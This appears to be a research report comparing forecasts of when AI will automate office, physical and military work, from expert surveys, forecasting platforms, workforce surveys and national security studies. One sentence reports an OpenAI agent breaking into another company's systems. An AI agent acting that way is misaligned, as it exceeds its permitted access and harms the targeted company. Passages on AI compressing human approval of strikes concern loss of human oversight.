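In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 when AI systems would be able to do different shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. Among the 164 who completed the survey, the median respondent saw an even chance that AI systems could collectively do half of these tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. By these median forecasts, the step from 90% to 99% would take as long as everything before it. Fifteen respondents gave at least one answer that amounted to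 "never" for 99% of tasks, compared with six for 90%. Because the same people answered about every share, differences between groups cannot explain the longer forecasts for larger shares.

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers in late 2019. They asked a new sample when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 50% date was 2060. They also asked people who had taken the 2016 survey its question about "every task" again, and the 49 whose answers they could match gave a 50% date of 2076.

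| Survey | What machines can do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 50% of paid tasks | 2028 |
| | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
| | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, new sample | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, recontacted sample | Every task | 2076 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task | 2061 |
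| | Every job | 2136 or 2138 |

Each date for 2018 is the survey year plus the median wait. None of the questions with thresholds below 100% required machines to be cheaper than people, which should also make their dates earlier.

The 16-year gap between the 2019 dates for most tasks (2060) and all tasks (2076) may not be due to the harder milestone, because different people gave the two dates and the recontacted group was small. The full 2016 sample is a better comparison. When Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed its answers on "every task" with their own method, they got a 50% date of 2058, two years earlier than the 2019 date for most tasks. The closeness of those two dates could be a coincidence, since opinions may have shifted in the three years between the surveys, and AI Impacts notes that the 2019 survey altered many of the original questions.

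If it is not, people seem to read "every task" as almost every task when they see that question alone, and to take the last few percent seriously only when a survey makes them compare 90% with 99%. The questions about jobs in the AI Impacts surveys also make respondents compare, because they ask for the last job before asking about all jobs. On this account, the date for HLMI is too early for its literal definition, and the date for FAOL is closer to what researchers would expect if they thought about the hardest cases.

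Another result from the 2023 survey gives some support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far AI in their own research area had come toward human-level ability since they started working in it. If progress continued at the constant rate each answer implied, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. However, research areas such as speech recognition do not cover all human work, and researchers may work in the areas where progress is easiest. The result makes 2047 look reasonable as a date for most of what AI researchers study, but it is weak evidence about when the last jobs will be automated.

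This evidence favors the explanation that the two groups pictured different things. One group probably imagined typical, well-defined tasks, while the other had just thought of whole occupations and the hardest of them. A misreading about adoption and the missing assumption about science may have added to the gap, and extrapolation widened it. Nobody has tested this directly. The LessWrong post suggests asking some of the same people both questions, and checking whether people who were given harder narrow tasks also gave later dates for HLMI. The second check would be informative only if the tasks came first, which they did not in 2022. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and in 2025 the *FAQ* described its results as "coming soon".

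### What the gap says about the end of human work

The survey's dates, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every job, are both estimates of when automation will be feasible, so the 69 years between them don't measure how long employers, armies or governments will take to use the machines. The dates also come from different people, and no respondent predicted a 69-year delay. The survey therefore doesn't show that AI researchers expect people to go on working for about 70 years after machines can outperform them.

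Such a delay may still be real. Trelleborg's software and the decades factories took to benefit from electricity are reasons to expect one. But to measure it, researchers would have to ask the same respondents when machines could do a job and when employers would stop needing people for it. The conditional forecasts by Karger and colleagues come closer to this.

The gap shows that 2047 is a poor estimate of when human labor will stop being necessary. If respondents took "every task" to mean nearly every well-defined task, then HLMI could arrive in 2047 as forecast and there would still be some jobs that only people could do. The 2116 date is no better, because it depends heavily on extrapolation and on which job each respondent happened to name.

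The jobs in that remainder could give the people who do them far more leverage than their number suggests. The date for every job doesn't reflect this, because it counts all jobs alike. An army that had automated 49 of its 50 roles would still depend on the people in the last one if it couldn't operate without them, as might be true of the technicians who repair its drones. Conversely, a government could stop needing soldiers and officials long before FAOL if the only jobs machines still couldn't do were ones it could manage without, such as writing novels or proving theorems.

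## Newer forecasts of how fast work will be automated

Since the summer of 2025, researchers have asked experts, forecasters and workers narrower questions than AI Impacts did. Several of these questions separate office work from physical work, or separate what machines can do from how many people still have jobs. No group has estimated a date for every step, so any forecast of the order in which kinds of work will be automated has to combine several sources.

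### Machines that outperform people at office work

The expert panel LEAP is a three-year project, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Every month the institute surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when AGI will arrive. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

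The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming that it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Quoted alone, 2050 makes AGI sound closer than the experts think, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century. Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

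| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, about ten years later than the AI Impacts date of 2047 for machines doing every task, which is a more demanding milestone. The gap more likely reflects differences in respondents and methods than machines mastering all work a decade before they master office work. LEAP requires a product on the market, and its figures are medians, which Adamczewski found give later dates than the averages that AI Impacts uses. The gap therefore cannot be used to estimate how long physical work will take to catch up.

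Strictly speaking, panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This avoids arguments about whether a vague event has happened, but it makes the answers easy to misread. An earlier LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and launch post after readers criticized how it presented the answers. If every panelist expected 30% of the panel to choose "rapid progress", the average answer would be 30%, even if they were all certain that most of the panel would choose a different description.

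The AGI definition covers desk work in all sectors, so it includes tax inspectors, intelligence analysts and military planners, but not infantry or nurses. Read literally, the forecast date for AGI is also a forecast for most of the desk work in government and the armed forces. But people in those jobs could keep their leverage after AGI if an essential task is among the 10% that the definition doesn't require machines to master. Few firms would replace a worker with a machine that costs five times as much, though a government that distrusted its own officials might.

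The panel expects AI to be able to do long software tasks much sooner. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the longest software task a model can complete with 80% success, by how long the task takes a human. The median expert saw an even chance of that length reaching eight hours by 2030, about two decades before the conditional date for AGI. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. By May 8, METR had measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to what the panel expected for the end of the year.

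Experts and superforecasters have come to expect AI to have a larger impact. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The experts behind these averages disagreed a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty. Most forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies predicted. The experts may have been too cautious. Their median forecast gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by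 2040, and OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month. The panel gave its AGI dates before then.

### Good enough at most written tasks by 2030

Another way to forecast the automation of office work is to test AI on it and extend the trend. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on about 12,000 examples of tasks from a US government database of occupations. It included only tasks that had a written component and for which AI could cut the time needed by at least 10%. People with experience of the work then judged whether a manager would accept the result without edits.

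The leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate has been halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Two more halvings would cut a 30% failure rate to 7.5%, which fits the forecast by Mertens and colleagues that AI will succeed on 88% to 97% of attempts by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They treat this forecast as an upper bound because it assumes progress does not slow.

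Across all 41 models in the study, the chance of success depended only slightly on how long the task would take a person:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ T))

With T in minutes, the chance is about 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, in which AI improves at many tasks at once. The alternative is crashing waves, in which AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at one set of tasks to nearly always succeeding at them.

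If AI progress follows the rising-tide pattern, AI would become able to do different office jobs within a short time of each other. Average success ranged from about 50% on legal work to 69% on the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Success rates were rising by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, so that gap is about two years of progress. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, occupations were decades apart. If the rising-tide pattern holds, AI would become good enough at written work in companies, ministries and military headquarters at about the same time, and any long gap between them would come from differences in how quickly they adopted it.

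An AI that does single tasks well enough is still a long way from replacing a worker. Suppose a caseworker completes 20 tasks a day and AI has an independent 92% chance of getting each one right. It would get all 20 right on fewer than one day in five (0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.19), and somebody would have to find the mistakes on the other days. This is one reason a forecast that AI will do most written tasks well enough by 2030 is compatible with LEAP's much later date for AI outperforming strong professionals in every office job.

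### How far behind physical work might be

Mertens and colleagues left out purely physical tasks, and LEAP covered robotics and AGI in separate waves. Karger and colleagues included physical work in the three scenarios for 2030 they gave respondents in their survey on the US economy.

| Scenario | Office and software work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes |
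| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | Robots can do dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can |
| Rapid | AI can surpass all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers | Robots can assist in any home or factory |

The scenarios assume that most physical work will be automated later than office work. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses every paralegal, while robots only "assist" in factories. Driving is an exception. In the moderate scenario, robotaxis can go anywhere even though AI has not yet overtaken clerical workers. Truck drivers were also among the first workers expected to become replaceable in the AI Impacts survey.

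But respondents did not estimate how long the lag would be. Someone who expected AI to surpass paralegals by 2030 and robots to reach factories ten years later had to choose whichever scenario fitted best overall. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were a little more skeptical, with 45% for slow and 13% for rapid.

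### Why employment could fall long after machines can do the work

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They analyzed answers from 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of the experts they invited completed it, so those who did may be unusually interested in the subject.

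A capability counted toward a scenario only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The rapid scenario therefore comes close to feasibility for a large share of jobs by 2030. Economists expected the effects on work to take much longer:

| Economists' median forecast in the rapid scenario | Recent level | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 3% | 24% | 62% |
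| Adults in the labor force | 62.6% | 59.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55% | 52% | 45% |

On this view, AI overtakes people at much of their work, and its use then spreads over the following decades. Twenty years after AI overtakes them, most adults still have or want a job. The other groups gave similar forecasts for participation in 2050, from 54% among AI experts to 58% among the public. Economists most often said growth would stay modest because earlier technologies, such as cars and personal computers, took decades to spread. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips.

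Only part of the forecast fall in labor force participation is due to AI. In the slow scenario, economists expected participation to fall from 62% to 59.2% by 2050, largely because the population is aging. In the rapid scenario, they expected it to fall a further 4.2 percentage points, which Karger and colleagues attribute to AI. This further fall equals about 11 million people and is 60% of the total, though they round these figures to 10 million and "roughly half". The slow scenario also includes some AI progress, so the comparison measures only the effect of faster progress.

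Labor force participation is also a poor measure of workers' leverage, because people could keep their jobs while employers came to depend on them less. In the rapid scenario, workers' share of output falls by about ten percentage points, or by about 15 according to the AI experts.

The economists were less certain than their median forecasts suggest. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full forecasts for the rapid scenario and found about a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was about 45% to 65%.

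That range helps to explain what experts disagree about. Overall, economists expected participation of 58.3% in 2050. If the rapid scenario has a 14% chance and would bring participation down to 55%, the forecast x for the other scenarios must satisfy:

58.3 = 0.14 × 55 + 0.86 × x

This gives about 58.8%, so learning that AI progress had been rapid would lower the typical forecast by only about four points, while the forecasts for the rapid scenario alone span 20 points. The calculation treats medians as means, but it agrees with a fuller analysis by Karger and colleagues, who found that economists disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will exist. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore not settle when workers become dispensable.

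### What workers and an AI company's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own employees mostly the same questions about AI. Employed adults thought, on average, that AI would be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic staff said 75%, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers.

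Some of this gap reflects differences in the two groups' jobs. US workers include nurses, cooks and electricians, while an AI company employs mostly people who work at a computer. If cognitive work is easier to automate, the two groups should give different answers even if they agree about AI. But they also disagreed on a question unrelated to their own jobs, as 91% of the staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

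Staff also have more experience of what AI can do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults said it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less. This experience may help staff predict what is coming, or it may lead them to overestimate how easily other employers could reorganize around AI. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and many staff will have a financial interest in its success. Their answers do not represent the company's own forecast.

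The surveys also differed slightly. The US adults came from an opt-in online panel, and the results for each question exclude the 12% to 21% of them who answered "don't know". Staff could not choose "don't know" but could skip questions.

Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention now limits how much AI agents can usefully produce at Anthropic. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The company still needs employees to direct and check the work, but junior technical positions have become a smaller share of its hiring. Experienced staff may therefore keep their bargaining power for some time after people starting their careers have lost theirs.

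People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong among AI company staff and the public. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ in their experience of AI, not in how they think the labor market works. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree mostly about AI's economic effects, but the two studies can both be right because Karger and colleagues looked only at disagreement among economists.

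Economic assumptions still make a large difference to the results. Anthropic put each person's answers into its economic model, which produced economic growth of 5.4% in 2030 for the median US adult and 17.1% for the median employee. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only about 3.3% a year in the second half of the 2020s, even in the rapid scenario. Ordinary Americans are unlikely to expect faster AI progress than that scenario describes, so the difference probably comes from the model. The typical adult's answers led to unemployment of only around 5% in 2030, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030*.

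### Which jobs would shrink first

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, which combines many people's forecasts for US jobs up to 2035. In the first round, forecasters expected total employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, while the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of about 3%. They expected the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2% and the least exposed to grow by 4.6%. They expected the largest falls among software developers, financial specialists and people who sell services, and they expected the number of nurses, restaurant servers and schoolteachers to grow.

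The forecasters also expected the average working week to shrink from 38 hours to 34, which a count of jobs would not show. With 3% fewer people working as well, total hours would fall by about 13%. Some of that fall might not show up in official figures if people stay at work but do less.

The position of software developers looks odd next to the AI Impacts survey, in which AI researchers were forecast to be the last of four occupations automated. But an employer can cut developers as soon as each one gets more done with AI, well before machines can do the whole job. Employment in a particular occupation can therefore fall early, even though total employment may not fall until long after AI becomes capable.

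Exposure scores estimate how much of a job AI could help with. In a widely used version by Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts fully if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts as half if that would require additional software. A job with ten tasks would score 0.6 if four counted fully and another four counted as half. The score does not account for robots, laws or customers' preferences.

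Metaculus found that its forecasts mostly follow exposure scores, with teachers and warehouse workers among the exceptions. Much of a teacher's work involves language, but forecasters also considered classroom norms and whether parents and voters would fight to keep human teachers. For warehouse workers, they had to judge how quickly employers would install robots. The forecasters disagreed about speed. One expected employment to fall by about 11%, counting people who give up looking for work. Another noted that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve after 2010, even though their work was already effectively obsolete.

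The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected a different pattern. They forecast how the labor force would be divided among broad types of work:

| Share of the labor force | 2025 | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| Blue-collar | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| Care and service | 46% | 53% | 57% |

Allowing for the smaller labor force in the rapid scenario, economists' forecasts imply that rapid progress would leave about a seventh fewer white-collar workers and nearly a third fewer blue-collar workers in 2050 than they otherwise expect. AI experts and superforecasters expected larger white-collar losses, putting the white-collar share in the rapid scenario at 18% and 16%, respectively.

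The rapid scenario already assumes capable robots by 2030, so any delay between cognitive and physical abilities would be long past by 2050. Economists' forecasts for 2050 therefore reflect which workers employers would replace and which services customers would still want from people, and don't imply that machines will master physical work first. The Metaculus forecasts stop in 2035, when a delay in robotics could still protect manual workers. Together, the forecasts suggest that AI will master most cognitive tasks before most physical ones, but they don't show whether office workers or manual workers will lose more jobs in the long run.

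Karger and colleagues also asked how employment would change between 2025 and 2030 in 43 groups of occupations, including the armed forces. Economists most often expected growth in groups such as military jobs, health professionals and personal care workers, and decline in groups such as clerks. The results were much the same in the rapid scenario and showed no relationship with exposure scores.

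This is one of the few surveys that cover both soldiers and office workers, and its results fit an order in which clerical work is automated before fighting. But each economist ranked only ten of the occupation groups, so about 16 economists judged each group. They also forecast headcount, not what machines could do. An army can recruit more people because its government fears a war, even while it buys machines that could later replace them.

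## What national security experts forecast about the military

National security experts have forecast when AI will match human intelligence, when new weapons will be ready for use and how likely AI is to become part of nuclear command systems. None of the forecasts gives a date by which an army could do without soldiers, but they help show which military jobs machines could take over early and which experts want to keep for people.

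### When security practitioners expect AGI

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 US national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, including retired generals and former under secretaries. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one of the survey's authors said at its launch that the Forecasting Research Institute had found such people very difficult to reach.

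IST recruited a convenience sample, inviting 350 people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions and offering $150 for a completed survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample may overrepresent people who already see AI as an important policy issue. No one outside the United States took part. More than half of participants named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, while 35% named defense, command or weapons. The results therefore reflect the views of people who work on AI policy more than those of field commanders.

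The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains", and superintelligence as AI that significantly surpasses humans in both respects in all domains. Respondents estimated the years by which each had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The median 50% date was 2032 for AGI and 2038 for superintelligence. Most respondents (80%) put their 50% date for AGI at 2035 or earlier. Twenty respondents thought AI would never advance from AGI to superintelligence.

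These dates are for AI's capabilities rather than its use by armies. Neither definition mentions cost or robots, or specifies how independently the AI would act. An AI that knew as much as the best military planner in 2032 might still be unable to repair a tank, and the law might still forbid it to choose targets.

The 2032 date is also earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional median of 2050. LEAP defines AGI more strictly, but the people in the IST sample may also expect faster progress, which could be why they work on AI policy. Nineteen of the 111 respondents gave years in an impossible order, such as a 90% date earlier than their 50% date, so some were probably not used to making forecasts in this form.

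Events since the survey may have changed some of the experts' views. Mauro reports that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and closed just before an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems.

Respondents answered more than 70 questions, but none was about when machines could do the work of armed forces. The closest result is that 57% expected benefits from combining AI with robotics within ten years. Those benefits could include robots that only carry soldiers' equipment as well as robots that replace soldiers, so the result doesn't show when respondents expected armed forces to be automated.

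### When new military technologies could be ready

In *Negative Multiplicity* (2022), an older study for a peace research institute in Hamburg, Favaro, Renic and Kühn did ask about military technology directly. In the autumn of 2021, they had 30 experts forecast twelve technologies in the United States, Russia and China. Four were uses of AI: command and intelligence, weapons, cyber operations, and information warfare. The others were two military uses of quantum technology, anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, physical and mental enhancement of soldiers, and synthetic biology.

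The experts scored each technology's readiness from 1 to 9 for 2021, 2030 and 2040. Scores of 1 to 3 meant research, 4 to 6 development and 7 to 9 deployment. They expected about half of the technologies to be deployable by 2030 and all twelve by 2040, in all three countries. They considered AI for cyber operations already deployable in 2021 and gave it identical scores for 2030 and 2040.

A technology could be "deployable" without automating much military work. It scored 7 once someone had demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment, and 9 once a system had been proven there. Targeting software, for example, could score 9 in an army that still employed as many soldiers as before. The instructions were also somewhat confusing, because they described readiness as "adoption and application" by armed forces, while the scale measured technical maturity.

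The 2040 date is also doubtful because it was the last year the experts were asked about, which Favaro and colleagues acknowledge may have anchored their answers. All 30 experts were based in Western Europe or North America, and they answered before ChatGPT's release and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Favaro and colleagues also cite a review of forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, which found them fairly accurate overall but less so for technologies that gather and process information. If that still holds, the forecasts for AI deserve less trust than those for lasers or missiles.

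### Nuclear command and armed vessels

*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, September 2022) contains forecasts of much more precisely defined events. They came from Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, who rank in the top 2% of its users for accuracy. A neural network, the kind of software behind most current AI, counted only if it was an essential component of a task in nuclear command systems, such as planning a missile's path, selecting targets or removing noise from signals. A vessel counted only if it carried offensive weapons outside tests and exercises.

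| Median forecast in 2022 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network in nuclear command systems by January 2028, publicly known by January 2038 | 20% | 15% |
| Armed uncrewed naval vehicle in service: 25% date | May 2024 | October 2024 |
| Armed uncrewed naval vehicle in service: 50% date | September 2025 | May 2026 |
| Armed uncrewed naval vehicle in service: 75% date | November 2027 | After January 2028 |

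The nuclear figures look as if the forecasters expected the United States to move first, but they thought China more likely to use neural networks in this way. The published figure is lower for China because the event also had to become public:

P(event counts) = P(integrated by 2028) × P(public by 2038, if integrated)

One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of integration and a 35% chance that the public would learn of it if it happened, or a 21% chance of both. For China, the same forecaster gave 70% and 15%, or about a 10% chance of both. Secrecy is a problem for any forecast about armed forces, because a country could automate a military function years before anyone outside could confirm it, whereas a layoff at a bank soon becomes public.

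Neither event would eliminate the need for people. The nuclear forecast covers a network that cleans up a radar signal while an older system checks the result, and officers would still decide whether to launch. The naval forecast includes remotely controlled boats, which still need operators, though they work somewhere safer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that the LEAP panel made in May and June 2026, in a separate wave from its questions on security and geopolitics. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military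 systems. Many panelists therefore seem to expect armies to trust AI with dangerous work. But the military category includes systems that only assist a human, so the forecast doesn't show that they expect AI to replace soldiers.

### Which military work machines could take over first

An army is a collection of very different jobs, and these forecasts make more sense when applied to each kind of work separately.

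Analysis and cyber operations will probably be automated first. When asked where AI offers the military most, 73% of IST respondents chose cyber defense and 61% chose intelligence analysis. Of the 42 who answered a section on cybersecurity, 92% thought current AI agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82% thought they could match human experts on specific tasks. This work is done on computers, so it should become automatable at about the same time as similar civilian office work. The Hamburg experts added that armies have a reason to adopt AI quickly here, because people cannot watch whole networks continuously. Intelligence analysts may keep their jobs longer, since many IST respondents wanted a person to check the AI's output.

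IST respondents named logistics among the military uses of AI. Logistics involves both office work and physical work. Software could soon work out which bases need fuel and when, but delivering the fuel in a war zone is harder to automate, and none of these security forecasts includes a date for that.

Drones are the part of combat closest to automation. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that the country is striving for "full autonomy", but reports that the war has not yet produced a fully autonomous battlefield. A drone that finds and attacks targets by itself doesn't need a pilot, but it may still need people to transport, arm and repair it.

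The need for testing could slow the automation of combat. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, argues that real-world testing is essential to uncover hidden failures in AI weapons, and that relying only on simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights. She wants governments to build physical test ranges. An army can use its existing intelligence reports to test software that sorts them, but testing how a weapon behaves in a crowded street is harder. This is one reason to expect analysis to be automated before combat, although a country at war may accept weapons that have had little testing.

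Ground forces will probably take longer to automate. No forecast in these studies concerns robots that can hold a street or search a house. The closest is for the Hamburg category of AI for weapons, which covers everything from battles between ships to fighting insurgents in cities. Two of the other Hamburg technologies, physical enhancement (such as exoskeletons) and mental enhancement, are useful only if armies still have soldiers.

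These soldiers matter most for the check described at the start, because they are the ones a government would order to fire on a crowd. Several of the Hamburg experts said states might use AI weapons against their own populations. Breaking up a protest is easier than holding territory against another army, and a government might be able to do it with armed drones and a few loyal operators. Soldiers could then lose their leverage at home while the army still needed them to fight abroad.

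Command is harder to place in the order of automation, because machines could take over in practice while officers remain in charge on paper. The risk IST respondents ranked highest, which 62% put in their top three, was that AI would speed up military decisions beyond what human commanders can handle. Suppose analysts need an hour to find a target and an officer needs ten minutes to approve a strike. Approval takes 14% of the total time. If AI finds the target in one minute, approval takes 91%, and the officer becomes the main cause of delay. An army facing a faster enemy would be tempted to cut the ten minutes to a few seconds, so the officer would still approve each strike but would have no time to find a reason to refuse.

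Launching nuclear weapons is likely to be the last function governments hand over to AI, if they ever do. Of the 42 IST respondents who answered questions on nuclear weapons, half thought the risks of using current or near-term AI in nuclear command systems outweighed the benefits, and 21% viewed its use positively. Respondents trusted current AI with protective functions but hardly at all with command. Some worried that a weaker nuclear state, afraid of losing its weapons in a first strike, would build a system that retaliates automatically. Such a state could automate nuclear launch before much of the rest of its military.

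### Where experts want to keep people in charge

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked which limits respondents would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm:

| Proposed limit | Share in favor |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control nuclear command systems autonomously | 89% |
| AI must not start military action that could cause escalation between states | 70% |
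| AI must not conduct cyber operations autonomously | 67% |
| AI must not escalate operations autonomously | 65% |
| AI must not use lethal force without human authorization | 56% |

The most widely supported limit, that humans must decide on nuclear use, would leave only a president and a small number of officers able to refuse. Requiring a human to authorize lethal force would preserve many more roles, but only a small majority proposed it. The other 44% may have thought this rule too broad or impossible to enforce, and did not necessarily want autonomous killing. If policy follows these views, combat will be automated well before nuclear launch.

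Even a rule requiring a human to authorize lethal force might save few soldiers' jobs. One officer could satisfy it by authorizing strikes by a thousand drones, even if those drones had replaced a thousand pilots who could have refused. The answers also show what practitioners would like to happen rather than what they predict. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found little confidence that institutions were ready to put safeguards in place.

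### Why armies could be slow to adopt AI

IST respondents mostly blamed institutions, not technology, for holding back military AI. About a quarter of the answers on constraints mentioned slow, outdated procurement. Others described a shortage of staff who understand AI, and data split between separate systems across the armed forces, often at different levels of classification. One respondent thought leaders underestimated how hard it is to fit AI into military equipment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the Pentagon has struggled for decades to turn promising prototypes into equipment that troops use, from cloud computing to drone swarms.

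These obstacles delay adoption without changing what machines can do. If machines could replace analysts at both a bank and an army in 2032, the bank might replace its analysts several years before the army because it can buy software more quickly and combine its data more easily. Such delays would put military office work behind similar work in private firms, but perhaps not behind the civil service, which has its own procurement rules and old computer systems.

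The Hamburg experts expected great-power rivalry to be the main reason the United States, Russia and China develop these technologies. They also thought legal and ethical limits would hold back the United States more than Russia or China on AI for command and intelligence. An army that sees a rival gain an advantage may accept machines that a careful employer would reject. The pressure to do so is strongest for drones and cyber operations, where a few seconds can decide the outcome, and weaker for payroll or recruitment.

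Armies care about danger and speed as well as cost, so they could automate jobs in a different order from the economy. A drone pilot could be replaced before a military accountant, even if the accountant's job is easier to automate.

### What governments decided in 2026

US policy in 2026 mostly favored faster adoption. In its January AI strategy, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. In a June memorandum, the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomy in weapons and to give soldiers and intelligence analysts access to the most advanced AI models sooner. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe both documents. Earlier access to the models should bring forward the automation of analysis, while the effect on weapons depends on what the new policy permits.

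The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its work on drones. An internal memo of November 30 sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). This pushes the automation of drones earlier, since a single command could settle questions that separate programs now handle. The date is only a target for opening the command and does not indicate how many pilots or soldiers the command will replace.

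In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but did not include a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. If the ban becomes law, it would delay the automation of nuclear launch indefinitely, but AI could still help choose the targets presented to a president.

AI companies can also delay military automation. Anthropic's contract talks with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. An army that replaces soldiers with AI depends on the companies that supply the AI, so those companies could gain some of the leverage that soldiers had. They would have little leverage if another company were willing to supply the same system.

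International rules are further off. The research institute SIPRI had noted that the mandate of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons would end in 2026, with the next steps still undecided. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21 to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

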